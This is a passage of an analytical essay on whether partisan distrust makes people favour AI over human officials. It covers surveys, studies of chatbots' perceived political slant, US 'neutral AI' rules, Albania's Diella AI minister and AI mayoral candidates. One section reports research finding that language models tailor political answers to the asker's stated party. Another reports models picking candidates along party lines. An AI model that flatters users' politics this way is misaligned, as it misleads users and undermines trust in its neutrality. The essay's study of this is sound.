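The survey experiment from the University of Exeter suggests that people's opinion of a decision-maker depends partly on which alternative they have just considered. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with AI and once with human recruiters. Only the order of the questions varied.

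People worried less about AI after thinking about the recruiters, so a politician who wants to hand tax audits to AI would benefit from first telling stories about biased auditors. The reverse effect, on opinions of the recruiters, is more surprising. Raising the possibility of AI could reduce confidence in the people who do the job now, even if nobody has accused them of anything.

Florian Stoeckel, a professor at Exeter who worked on the study, says this could make people more open to AI in some contexts, but not that they will necessarily prefer it. The experiment measured worry about discrimination. It didn't ask participants to choose between humans and AI, and the recruiters had no party affiliation. The results show that opinions of humans and machines change in relation to each other. This makes it more plausible that hostility to an officeholder could improve AI's image, but the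 results don't show that party hostility has this effect.

### Israel's judicial crisis

A real political crisis in Israel is closer to the situation in link 2. In early 2023, the country's new right-wing government announced a plan to weaken the courts, which set off mass protests. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis between 3 and 5 April 2023 and compared the right, whose parties were in power, with a combined group from the center and left.

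On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, people on the right rated the government 48.8 on average, while people on the center-left rated it 11.6. The center-left was also more supportive of using AI in government decisions, averaging 3.14 on a six-point scale compared with 2.85 on the right. This difference of about 0.29 standard deviations is consistent with the incumbency prediction. But both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so even the center-left leaned against using AI in government decisions on average.

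Gur and colleagues had another reason to expect this result. Earlier research had found that people on the left are more open to new things, and in this survey the center-left also felt warmer toward AI, so the same difference might have appeared under a left-wing government. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that separating ideology from opinions of the government would require studies in other countries and political situations.

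Differences within each group are more informative because they keep ideology roughly constant. On the center-left, people who felt less able to influence politics were slightly more supportive of AI, which fits the idea that people turn to a machine when they have no other way to limit a government. But coldness toward the government did not independently predict support for AI on the center-left or on the right. This is weak evidence against link 2, because the analysis included many overlapping measures, including how useful and legitimate people thought AI was, and could have hidden any effect that coldness had through them.

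The questions also described AI as a tool for governing without saying who would control it, so some opponents of the government may have imagined a system that would restrain ministers, while others may have imagined one that would serve those ministers.

### Partisans judge the machine too

Polarized people may also check an AI for signs of the other side's politics, whereas the studies so far treat AI as something people turn to when they dislike the human. In *Does identity matter in legitimacy judgments on algorithmic governance?*, Karpa and Gritsenko asked 2,040 people in Finland to judge automated systems for authorizing asylum. Opinions depended strongly on affective polarization. Respondents judged a system very harshly when its design had what Karpa and Gritsenko call "moral red flags", features that violated what the respondent's political camp considered morally acceptable.

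In a British follow-up, *Feeling the Algorithm*, Karpa and Gritsenko ran two survey experiments with 3,000 residents and interviewed 70 people about systems that decide in advance whether travelers may enter the country. Most people didn't understand how the systems worked but had strong feelings about them. They gave lower ratings to systems that seemed to conflict with their policy preferences, and they favored familiar arrangements regardless of what those arrangements did.

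These results matter for link 2 because a machine has to follow some policy. An AI that decides asylum claims must be more or less generous, and partisans on both sides will notice which. In the tax-audit model, a lean of an eighth of the distance between the parties is enough to make one side refuse the machine. Karpa and Gritsenko's results suggest that affective polarization makes people quicker to notice such a lean and angrier about it, so the hostility that leads them to reject an opponent could also lead them to reject most machines. Interest rates may be an exception because few voters can tell what a partisan interest rate would look like.

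Because people prefer familiar arrangements, they are at first reluctant to replace human officials with AI. After a few years of automated decisions, the same preference would make them reluctant to go back to human officials.

### Conservatives wanted AI rule under a Republican president

If distrust of incumbents were the main reason to want AI in government, liberals should have been the keenest in late 2025, when Trump was president. The Rasmussen poll of voters under 40 found the reverse. Its questions gave respondents only reasons to say yes, but liberals and conservatives heard the same reasons. The Washington Times (2025) published the results by ideology:

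| Proposal | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy decisions | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| AI determines people's rights | 50% | 34% | 25% |
| AI controls the world's largest militaries | 49% | 33% | 24% |

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, said that conservatives are more cynical about institutions and more open to radical reform. Gallup had found a few weeks earlier that 92% of Republicans trusted the executive branch, but conservatives can trust the president and still distrust almost everyone else in government. The question was about a proposal to take power from "most human lawmakers", and it followed a remark about unpopular officials and agencies. A conservative who supported it with career civil servants or Democratic members of Congress in mind would have been choosing AI over opponents, as link 2 predicts.

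This explanation fits the military question less well, since Trump commanded the American forces that AI would have taken over, though some conservatives may have been thinking of China's army. The gap between conservatives and liberals was 25 to 27 points on all three questions, even though quite different people would lose power in each. Such a steady gap seems more likely to reflect a general difference in attitudes to AI, or to drastic proposals, than distrust of particular people.

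The poll took place only once, so it can't rule out an incumbency effect. Suppose that under Biden 65% of young conservatives and 20% of young liberals would have supported AI control of policy. When the presidency changed hands, both groups would then have moved as the tax-audit model predicts, and conservatives would still have been well ahead in 2025. But the poll does show that something else can have a larger influence than incumbency on who wants AI to govern, because the 27-point gap is wider than the 17-point shift in the imaginary electorate.

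The pollsters may already have the data for a better test, since 48% of their respondents approved of Trump's performance and 50% disapproved (Rasmussen Reports, 2025). Comparing approvers with disapprovers of the same ideology would come much closer to measuring distrust of the incumbent than comparing conservatives with liberals does.

### Support for AI since the 2024 election

A longer series of surveys also seems to contradict the prediction. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) set up an automated survey that has polled 11 Americans a day since April 2024 on whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had responded, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

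Average support rose until about April 2025 and then fell. It was 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey and 0.46 in the last 30. Republicans' support has been higher than Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. The survey reaches only about 330 people a month, so the month in which Republicans' support overtook Democrats' is uncertain, but the difference between the parties' trends over the whole period is too large to attribute to chance.

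Jones offers three possible explanations. Republicans may like the growing commercialization of AI, Democrats may dislike its association with Elon Musk, or people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party is in power. The third is close to the opposite of trust substitution, since it implies that support for AI rises among the winners of an election and falls among the losers. Jones also found slightly higher support among people who say that most people can be trusted (1.11) than among those who say you can't be too careful (0.89), another small piece of evidence against substitution.

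Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows a clearer change. Pew asked how confident people were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
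|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The first row matches what trust spillover predicts. After Democrats lost the presidency, their confidence in the government's handling of AI fell, while Republicans' rose. The second row is evidence against substitution. If people turned to AI when they lost confidence in the government, Democrats should have become more comfortable with the technology, or at least stayed as comfortable as before. Instead, their distrust of AI companies rose by six points, and Republicans' fell by seven.

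Neither survey directly contradicts *Ad Machina*, because a Democrat could oppose faster AI development under Trump but still prefer a machine to a Fed chair whom Trump controlled. The surveys do suggest that people increasingly associate AI with one party, a change that came after *Ad Machina*. In the summer of 2024, Democrats and Republicans had almost equally little confidence in AI companies, so both could plausibly see AI as an outsider. A Democrat who now associates AI with Trump's allies has less reason to choose it over Trump's appointee. Repeating the experiment today might show a weaker effect among Democrats than among Republicans, even though Democrats are out of power.

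### Separating polarization from party loyalty

*Ad Machina* is good evidence that people's support for AI depends on who would otherwise decide, but much weaker evidence that polarization is the cause. Partisans preferred their own side's officials long before affective polarization reached its current level, so DiGiuseppe and colleagues might have found some effect in the 1970s too. They cite America's polarization as a reason to expect their result, but their experiment varied only which president respondents read about.

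Naming the president also brings in both policy disagreement (d in the tax-audit model) and dislike (h). We can only guess which matters more for interest rates, but dislike seems more likely, as in the companion study of the Fed's independence.

The easiest way to check whether dislike of the other party matters would be to ask respondents for thermometer ratings of both parties before they read about the Fed chair. If it does matter, the text should have a larger effect on someone who rates their own party 80 points above the other than on someone who rates it 20 points above. But strongly polarized people also tend to follow politics closely, and might react more strongly for that reason alone.

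A more convincing experiment would vary how much respondents dislike the other party. Half would first read an accurate article showing that the other party's voters are less hostile than people think. Everyone would then learn the party of the official making the decision and choose between that official and an AI. If dislike leads people to choose the AI, the official's party should have a smaller effect on the choices of those who read the article.

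Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the official's party changes support for AI by 0.35 standard deviations, and the article cuts that effect in half. Researchers would need about 4,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, compared with about 2,500 in *Ad Machina*. If the article cut the effect by only a third, they would need about 9,200. Even a third may be optimistic, because Kelly's articles about polarization in Britain raised political trust by only 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations.

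The experiment should also offer a human who belongs to neither side. The voter in the tax-audit case chooses between a Republican appointee and an AI, but real governments can give a decision to a career civil servant, a judge or a board with members from both parties. Someone who fears a biased auditor may want a neutral one and not care whether it is a human or an AI. If respondents who strongly dislike the other party choose the civil servant over the AI, polarization increases demand for independent agencies, and it increases demand for AI only among people who no longer believe any human official can be neutral.

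## Will partisans go on seeing AI as neutral?

People who have given up on finding a neutral official will prefer an AI only if they think it is neutral. Link 2 holds only if supporters of both parties think so. If only Republicans consider an AI fair, Democrats will oppose giving it authority and will try to take that authority back when they win. Even a small lean can make one side refuse, as in the tax-audit model.

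Researchers find an AI's measured slant by scoring its answers to a fixed set of political questions, and its perceived slant by showing people its answers and asking which party the answers favor. Link 2 depends on perceived slant, because voters act on what they believe. Measured slant matters mainly because users, journalists and politicians can discover it and talk about it.

### Both parties see chatbots as leaning left

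The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall conducted the largest study of perceived slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, they collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The answers were anonymous, so a model's brand couldn't affect its rating. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models favored Democrats.

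*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people rated almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. The models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that people in a later round rated xAI's Grok as the furthest left.

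If this perception carried over to AI in government, support for AI would no longer switch from one party to the other when the governing party changed. A Democrat under a Republican governor would prefer the AI both to avoid the governor and because of its slant, while a Republican under a Democratic governor would see both options as favoring the other side. But in the Rasmussen poll, young conservatives were much more in favor of letting AI govern than young liberals were. Either these conservatives hadn't noticed a slant, or they didn't expect a chatbot's opinions on the death penalty to affect how an AI would run the country.

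Westwood and colleagues also instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. On the death penalty, for example, an original answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba called for abolition, while a neutral answer from a Google model gave the case for each side and stated that there was no consensus. People rated the neutral answers as less slanted and of higher quality, and the perceived slant shrank most among Republicans.

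Companies can make a chatbot look more neutral fairly easily. This helps less when people delegate decisions to AI, because the models looked neutral by declining to take a side. An AI that selects tax returns for audit has to choose some, and both parties can look at the list.

### The answers depend on who is asking

Measured slant is less stable than a single score suggests. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires. They then repeated many of the questions with an added sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. The table covers the 500 survey questions on which the two parties' supporters differ most, and the ranges show the lowest and highest of the six models.

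| What the person asking said about their politics | Share of questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' views |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

On the study's main measure, the shift toward Republicans was eight times as large as the shift toward Democrats. This is partly because the answers were already close to Democrats' views and had little room to move further. The models also seem to treat an anonymous questioner as a liberal. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the typical Democratic answer 75% of the time.

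The instructions given with the questions also matter. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of a Washington Post test that counted how often ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. The share of such answers fell to 62% without the test's 30-word limit, and to 34% without the rest of its instructions.

In everyday use, the adaptation appears to be much smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users in five states, just before the midterm elections. Each person asked the same questions in their own account, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes on and sometimes off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are preliminary, and two AI models scored the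 answers, which is a weakness because Hall found that AI ratings of slant often differ from people's.

A chatbot that adapts to each user could keep its reputation for neutrality, since a Democrat and a Republican could each find it fair while getting different answers. Fisher (2025) includes mirroring the user among several ways to approximate neutrality, along with refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views and offering a diverse set of models. These all work for conversation, but an office that audits taxpayers needs one list that applies to everyone. People who expect an audit AI to be as agreeable as their own chatbot will probably be disappointed.

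Adaptation also gives the opposition a reason for suspicion. The audit AI would take its instructions from the governor's office, and if one sentence about the questioner's politics can change a model's opinions, instructions from a partisan office might change the audit AI's choices. Törnberg and Schimmel tested opinions, not audits, so their results don't show that this would happen. But a Democrat who had read about those results might not trust a Republican governor's AI, even if the company that built it had been scrupulously fair.

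### A warning that the AI favors the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what happens when people learn that an AI may be against them. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone. Before the conversation, the researchers divided people at random into four groups:

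- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party.
- A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's views, which could affect its answers.
- The fourth read a similar warning, plus facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

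Both versions gave true facts about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Either party could therefore run a truthful advertisement that portrays the same company as an opponent.

ChatGPT changed minds in every group. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.93 in the third group and 0.86 in the fourth. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly held their belief, 34% of the control group abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of the fourth group. According to the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the general warning about bias made almost no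 difference. People evidently cared more about which party the AI favored than about whether it was biased.

For link 2, a side result matters more than the persuasion result. The strongest warning lowered support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy (d = −0.24). A randomly chosen person from the warned group would be more supportive than one from the control group about 43% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the warning had no effect. Gathering information is the lowest degree of authority, and the experiment didn't ask about letting AI decide. People might worry more about bias in that case, or they might already be so opposed that a warning could hardly lower their support.

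The drop is roughly as large as the average effect of the appointing president's party in *Ad Machina*, which was probably between 0.14 and 0.35 standard deviations. The two experiments covered different tasks, so subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. Still, a party might be able to stop its supporters from turning to AI with little more than a paragraph and a photograph.

Strong partisans did not react more strongly than weak ones. Nor did people who scored higher on affective polarization, which the researchers measured by asking, for example, whether respondents would want to stop seeing a friend they discovered supported the other party. This is surprising because Karpa and Gritsenko found in Finland that opinions of automated systems depended strongly on affective polarization. The American experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference between subgroups.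 If the result holds, AI could lose its reputation for neutrality among fairly moderate voters as well as those who hate the other side.

### People may listen to AI more than to an opponent

Other experiments show why AI might appeal to partisans. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, in which people read arguments against their own position on a policy. In each experiment, everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. People were more open to the arguments when they thought AI had written them. They were also more willing to share them and look for more information, and in the last experiment they felt less hostile toward the other side.

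Tormala explains that people assume a human opponent is biased, uninformed and trying to win, whereas they think AI is well informed and has no wish to persuade them. This is very close to the reasoning in link 2.

AI's advantage seems to disappear when the human it is compared with isn't a political opponent. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read messages on subjects such as paying college athletes. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points out of 100, but whether the label named an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody made no significant difference in either party. The researchers had chosen policies that don't divide the parties, and a policy expert is much less hostile than a political opponent. On health conspiracy theories, being seen as AI may even be a handicap, according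 to *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*.

The AI in Lu's experiments also had no company, owner or party. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that its advantage would shrink if readers learned that allies of the other party had built it. Being willing to hear an argument from an AI is also not the same as agreeing to let it make decisions.

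### AI becomes a partisan issue

American politicians did not at first divide over AI along party lines. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation. Neither party was yet identified with the issue, legislators often deferred to academics, and supporters of a bill could attach it to an uncontroversial subject. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed, lobbyists grew better organized, and legislators moved from vague principles to firm rules.

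Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. So the order does little to stop officials from prompting a model toward their own views.

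OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo issued in December, set out the detailed rules. Agencies must include the neutrality requirements in new contracts for language models. Companies seeking these contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures (GovExec, 2025). The Department of Energy put the memo into effect in May through its own *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

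The memo is less partisan than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. National security systems are exempt. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting companies evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

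A neutrality rule could in principle reassure both parties, much as a central bank's legal mandate does. But this one comes from a president most Democrats distrust, and it singles out a cause many of them support. It may lead Republicans to trust federal AI more, but Democrats have reason to think "neutral" now means acceptable to the White House. None of the experiments has tested either reaction.

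Some of the left's distrust has other causes. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention Democrats' concerns about racial and gender bias in AI, and a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers that arose in response to campaign donations by AI companies and their executives. A boycott of ChatGPT is a weak sign of hostility to AI in general, since people who cancel one chatbot can subscribe to another.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The parties did not simply split into one for AI and one against it. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, describe an early consensus that AI decided few votes, although fights over data centers were heated enough to reshape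 policy in important states. However, a voter could object to a nearby data center and still see AI as neutral enough to choose tax returns fairly.

### Choosing a chatbot by party

If partisans stop believing in a neutral AI, they may look for one that agrees with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two chatbots for checking news headlines. One relied on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, while most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one.

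These figures probably overstate the demand for partisan AI, because participants couldn't pick a neutral chatbot. In Hall's research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. This result may overstate the demand for neutrality, because people who agree with an answer may be more likely to call it both unslanted and good.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both chatbots. People mostly updated their views in line with the verdicts, even when the chatbot leaned the other way. Trust in a true headline rose by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot confirmed it, and fell by about as much when the chatbot wrongly called it false. People seem to prefer an AI from their own side but will listen to the other side's if that is what they have.

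Users already have some choice among chatbots. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports clear differences in how six chatbots handled political questions. It also cites preliminary research suggesting that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok, rather than the more neutral Perplexity, to check facts.

The research studio Convovo found a sharper contrast in October 2026, when it asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and required them to name one candidate in each. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. Even in heavily Republican districts, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 races.

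Those percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates. According to the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT named a Democrat in 75% of all its answers and Grok named a Republican in 66%. The result also depended on how the models got their information. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused to answer on all three attempts in 441 of 479 races. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the original question, and OpenAI says the test doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see.

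Only a year earlier, Hall's respondents had seen Grok as the most left-leaning model. The model may have changed, but the tests also differ. In Hall's, people judged answers about policy, while the later test forced the models to choose between candidates. Headlines may affect perceived neutrality more than these differences in method do. "Grok picks Republicans and GPT picks Democrats" is easy to remember and gives each party's supporters a reason to distrust one of the two models.

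### Neutral AI, no AI or rival AIs

Partisans could keep seeing AI as neutral, both parties could turn against it, or each could want its own AI in charge. The answer may differ by the kind of decision.

Partisans are most likely to go on seeing AI as neutral in technical work such as setting interest rates, where a partisan decision is hard to spot. Companies that sell to both parties' voters also have reason to keep their AI neutral, to avoid offending either group. Newspapers offer a partial precedent. Hall notes that almost 90% of American urban dailies that covered politics declared a party allegiance in 1870, and that many papers later began to compete on neutral facts. But cable television and the internet then brought partisan news back. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, most people did not yet have strong opinions about AI's political bias. AI could therefore still gain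 a reputation for neutrality, but whoever talks about bias first may have a large influence.

Both parties would turn against AI only if each decided that it favors the other side or threatens both parties. Most Democrats and most Republicans already want humans to keep control of it. However, the evidence suggests that people who think an AI is biased keep using it and learning from it. About three-quarters of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained after the strongest warning. Partisans therefore seem more likely to reject AI that makes public decisions than AI that answers questions. Rejection would break link 2, because distrust of a human opponent would no longer make AI look better.

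The third outcome fits best with how people choose chatbots, and Hall sees an advantage in it, because no single company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. But it works badly for public authority. A country can have both Republican and Democratic chatbots, but a tax office needs one system, and the governing party would probably choose it. In the tax-audit model, an AI that simply follows the party in office gives voters all the losses of party rule plus the machine's own mistakes, so voters who had just lost an election would have no reason to want it.

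The winners might want a loyal AI anyway, because it could apply their policies to more cases than their appointees could. That would also be voluntary delegation, but they would be acting out of confidence in their own side's AI instead of distrust of an opponent. None of these studies tested whether people would give authority to an AI that their own party controlled. Asking people to choose between that AI, a neutral one and an official from their own party would show whether they want an AI to be neutral.

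## Have voters and governments handed over authority for this reason?

Link 3 needs evidence from votes, laws and working systems, because people can prefer AI to an opponent for years without any government acting on that preference. A case supports the link only if someone gave AI real authority at least partly because they distrusted the other party. Many cases meet one condition, but hardly any meet both.

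### What a legislature does when its opponents run the executive

Political scientists have long studied how legislatures make a similar choice between writing the details of policy into law and leaving them to the executive. For *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined 257 major American laws from 1947 to 1992. They measured how much authority each law gave the executive, adjusting for limits such as deadlines and reporting requirements. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party, and more on complicated subjects, where officials knew more than legislators.

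In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014), Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel argue that gridlock can make legislators more willing to delegate. A law that suits both parties today can stop suiting them as prices, technology or the population change. If a minority can block amendments, whichever side gains from the change will refuse to amend the law. Legislators who foresee this may prefer to let an agency keep adjusting the policy, even if its views differ from their own.

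The tax-audit model helps to show when each argument applies. Suppose the parties' ideals are at −2 and +2, and the law starts at the center. Events are equally likely to push the policy all the way to either party's ideal, after which the party that benefits blocks any correction. Each party then expects a loss of 8, the same as under a coin-toss election. With an independent agency that keeps returning the policy to the center, with an error variance of 2, each party's expected loss would be 6, so both should delegate. But if the agency takes orders from a president of the other party, the majority in Congress expects a loss of 18 and should keep the outdated law. Even if each party held the presidency half the time, the average loss would be 10.

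Epstein and O'Halloran's finding applies better to an AI system run by the executive, because such a system is like an agency that takes orders from the president. A legislature that distrusts the governor would probably refuse to give the governor's AI new powers. Callander and Krehbiel's argument would fit an AI that, like an independent central bank, answers to a body outside either party's control.

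The executive often doesn't need permission, though, because an office that already has the power to choose audits can usually change how it chooses them. William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents have the most freedom to act alone when Congress is too divided to stop them. Polarization could therefore give AI more authority by deadlocking the legislature, without making anybody trust AI. In that case, the people who distrust the governor would have failed to prevent the transfer, whereas under link 3 they would have demanded it.

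### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet and said it would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism. If Diella had chosen the winners of government contracts, Albania would have let an AI make decisions that were subject to appeal, or even final.

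So far Diella seems to have done much less. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that a decree made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running the "virtual ministry". Eleven months after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described evaluating tenders as something Diella would "eventually" help with. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

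Charter 97 reports a more favorable assessment from experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But Diella had not begun to evaluate tenders, so this claim is hard to explain unless the system was already helping officials with some smaller task.

Partisan distrust is easy to find in Albania, where, DW reports, right-wing opposition lawmakers dispute the legitimacy of the election that returned Rama's Socialist Party to power. If distrust of opponents makes a neutral machine attractive, the opposition Democratic Party had a strong reason to want one in charge of the Socialist government's contracts. But its members shouted and banged on their desks when Rama presented Diella to parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*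 reports that the party's leader, Sali Berisha, announced a constitutional challenge. The party's parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, dismissed Diella as propaganda.

The Democrats had little reason to see Diella as neutral. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports that Rama claimed personal supervision over it, jokingly called it "my daughter" and emphasized its loyalty. The party's politicians reacted as the tax-audit model predicts when a machine follows the election winner, though the party's voters may have felt differently.

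Fear of the opposition doesn't explain Rama's decision either. The Socialists had just won their fourth general election in a row and had a secure majority, so they had little need to insure themselves against losing office. The model predicts that such a government would refuse a machine that actually took over the awarding of contracts. Corruption and Albania's hope of joining the European Union by 2030 are simpler explanations, and Rama gave up nothing by appointing a minister with no independent power.

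The corruption argument soon weakened when prosecutors accused the heads of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Investigators ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted. But the accusations show why replacing corruptible officials with AI may only shift the corruption to the people who build and run it.

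Diella's legal status remained in dispute for a year. The avatar's speech to parliament included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge by 39 Democratic members of parliament, for largely technical reasons. It found that the decrees affected only the prime minister's own duties, and that the lawmakers were not the right people to bring a dispute between branches of government. However, *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (Epoka e Re, 2026) reports that the court also said using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

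The government won the case, but the ruling gave Diella no authority of its own. The court's full reasons, published in November, describe Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement, not as a minister. Because it isn't a person, the rules on who can be a minister don't apply to it. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the decrees, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

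Rama has not given up on the idea. On 10 November 2026, the day after the court published its reasons, he said in Paris that Albania aimed to carry out public procurement entirely with AI (Aleksi, 2026, in *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*). A week later he presented a new centralized system. According to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), AI's role is to analyze risk, which sounds more like advising than deciding.

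### Candidates who promised to let AI decide

Elections test this more directly, because a few candidates have asked voters to put an AI in office. AlgorithmWatch traces the idea to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber, Evgeny Rodionov, organized a petition to put a virtual assistant called Alisa on the presidential ballot. There is no sign that he tried to register the candidacy.

In the best-known attempt, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, in April 2018. His posters showed a robot, and he promised that AI would analyze the city's data and set policy without personal interests. He finished last of three candidates, with about 4,000 votes, or roughly 9%. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He received about 3% of the vote. That summer Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as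 "AI Steve", an avatar that would gather voters' opinions for him to follow. He won 179 votes.

All three candidates were humans who promised to obey a machine, since the law would not have let the machine take office. A mayor who kept that promise would come close to giving AI the final decision. Matsuda's 9% is close to the tenth of Germans in König's survey who gave any real support to replacing politicians with AI, and far below the 41% in the Rasmussen poll. Voters may also have rejected these particular men or seen them as jokes.

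These elections are weak evidence about partisan distrust. The mayoral ballots in Tama and Cheyenne didn't divide candidates by party, so few voters would have been choosing between AI and a candidate from the opposing party. Miller complained about competence, after the city refused his request for public records. A fairer test would be a close race between two hated parties and a third, credible AI candidate, but no such race seems to have happened yet.

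### Letting a computer draw the districts

Partisan distrust is a much more obvious motive in redistricting. In most American states the legislature draws electoral districts, so the governing party can pack its opponents' voters into a few of them and win most of the rest. The economist William Vickrey proposed an automatic procedure as early as 1961 so that nobody with an interest in the boundaries would choose them, which is almost exactly the tax-audit argument.

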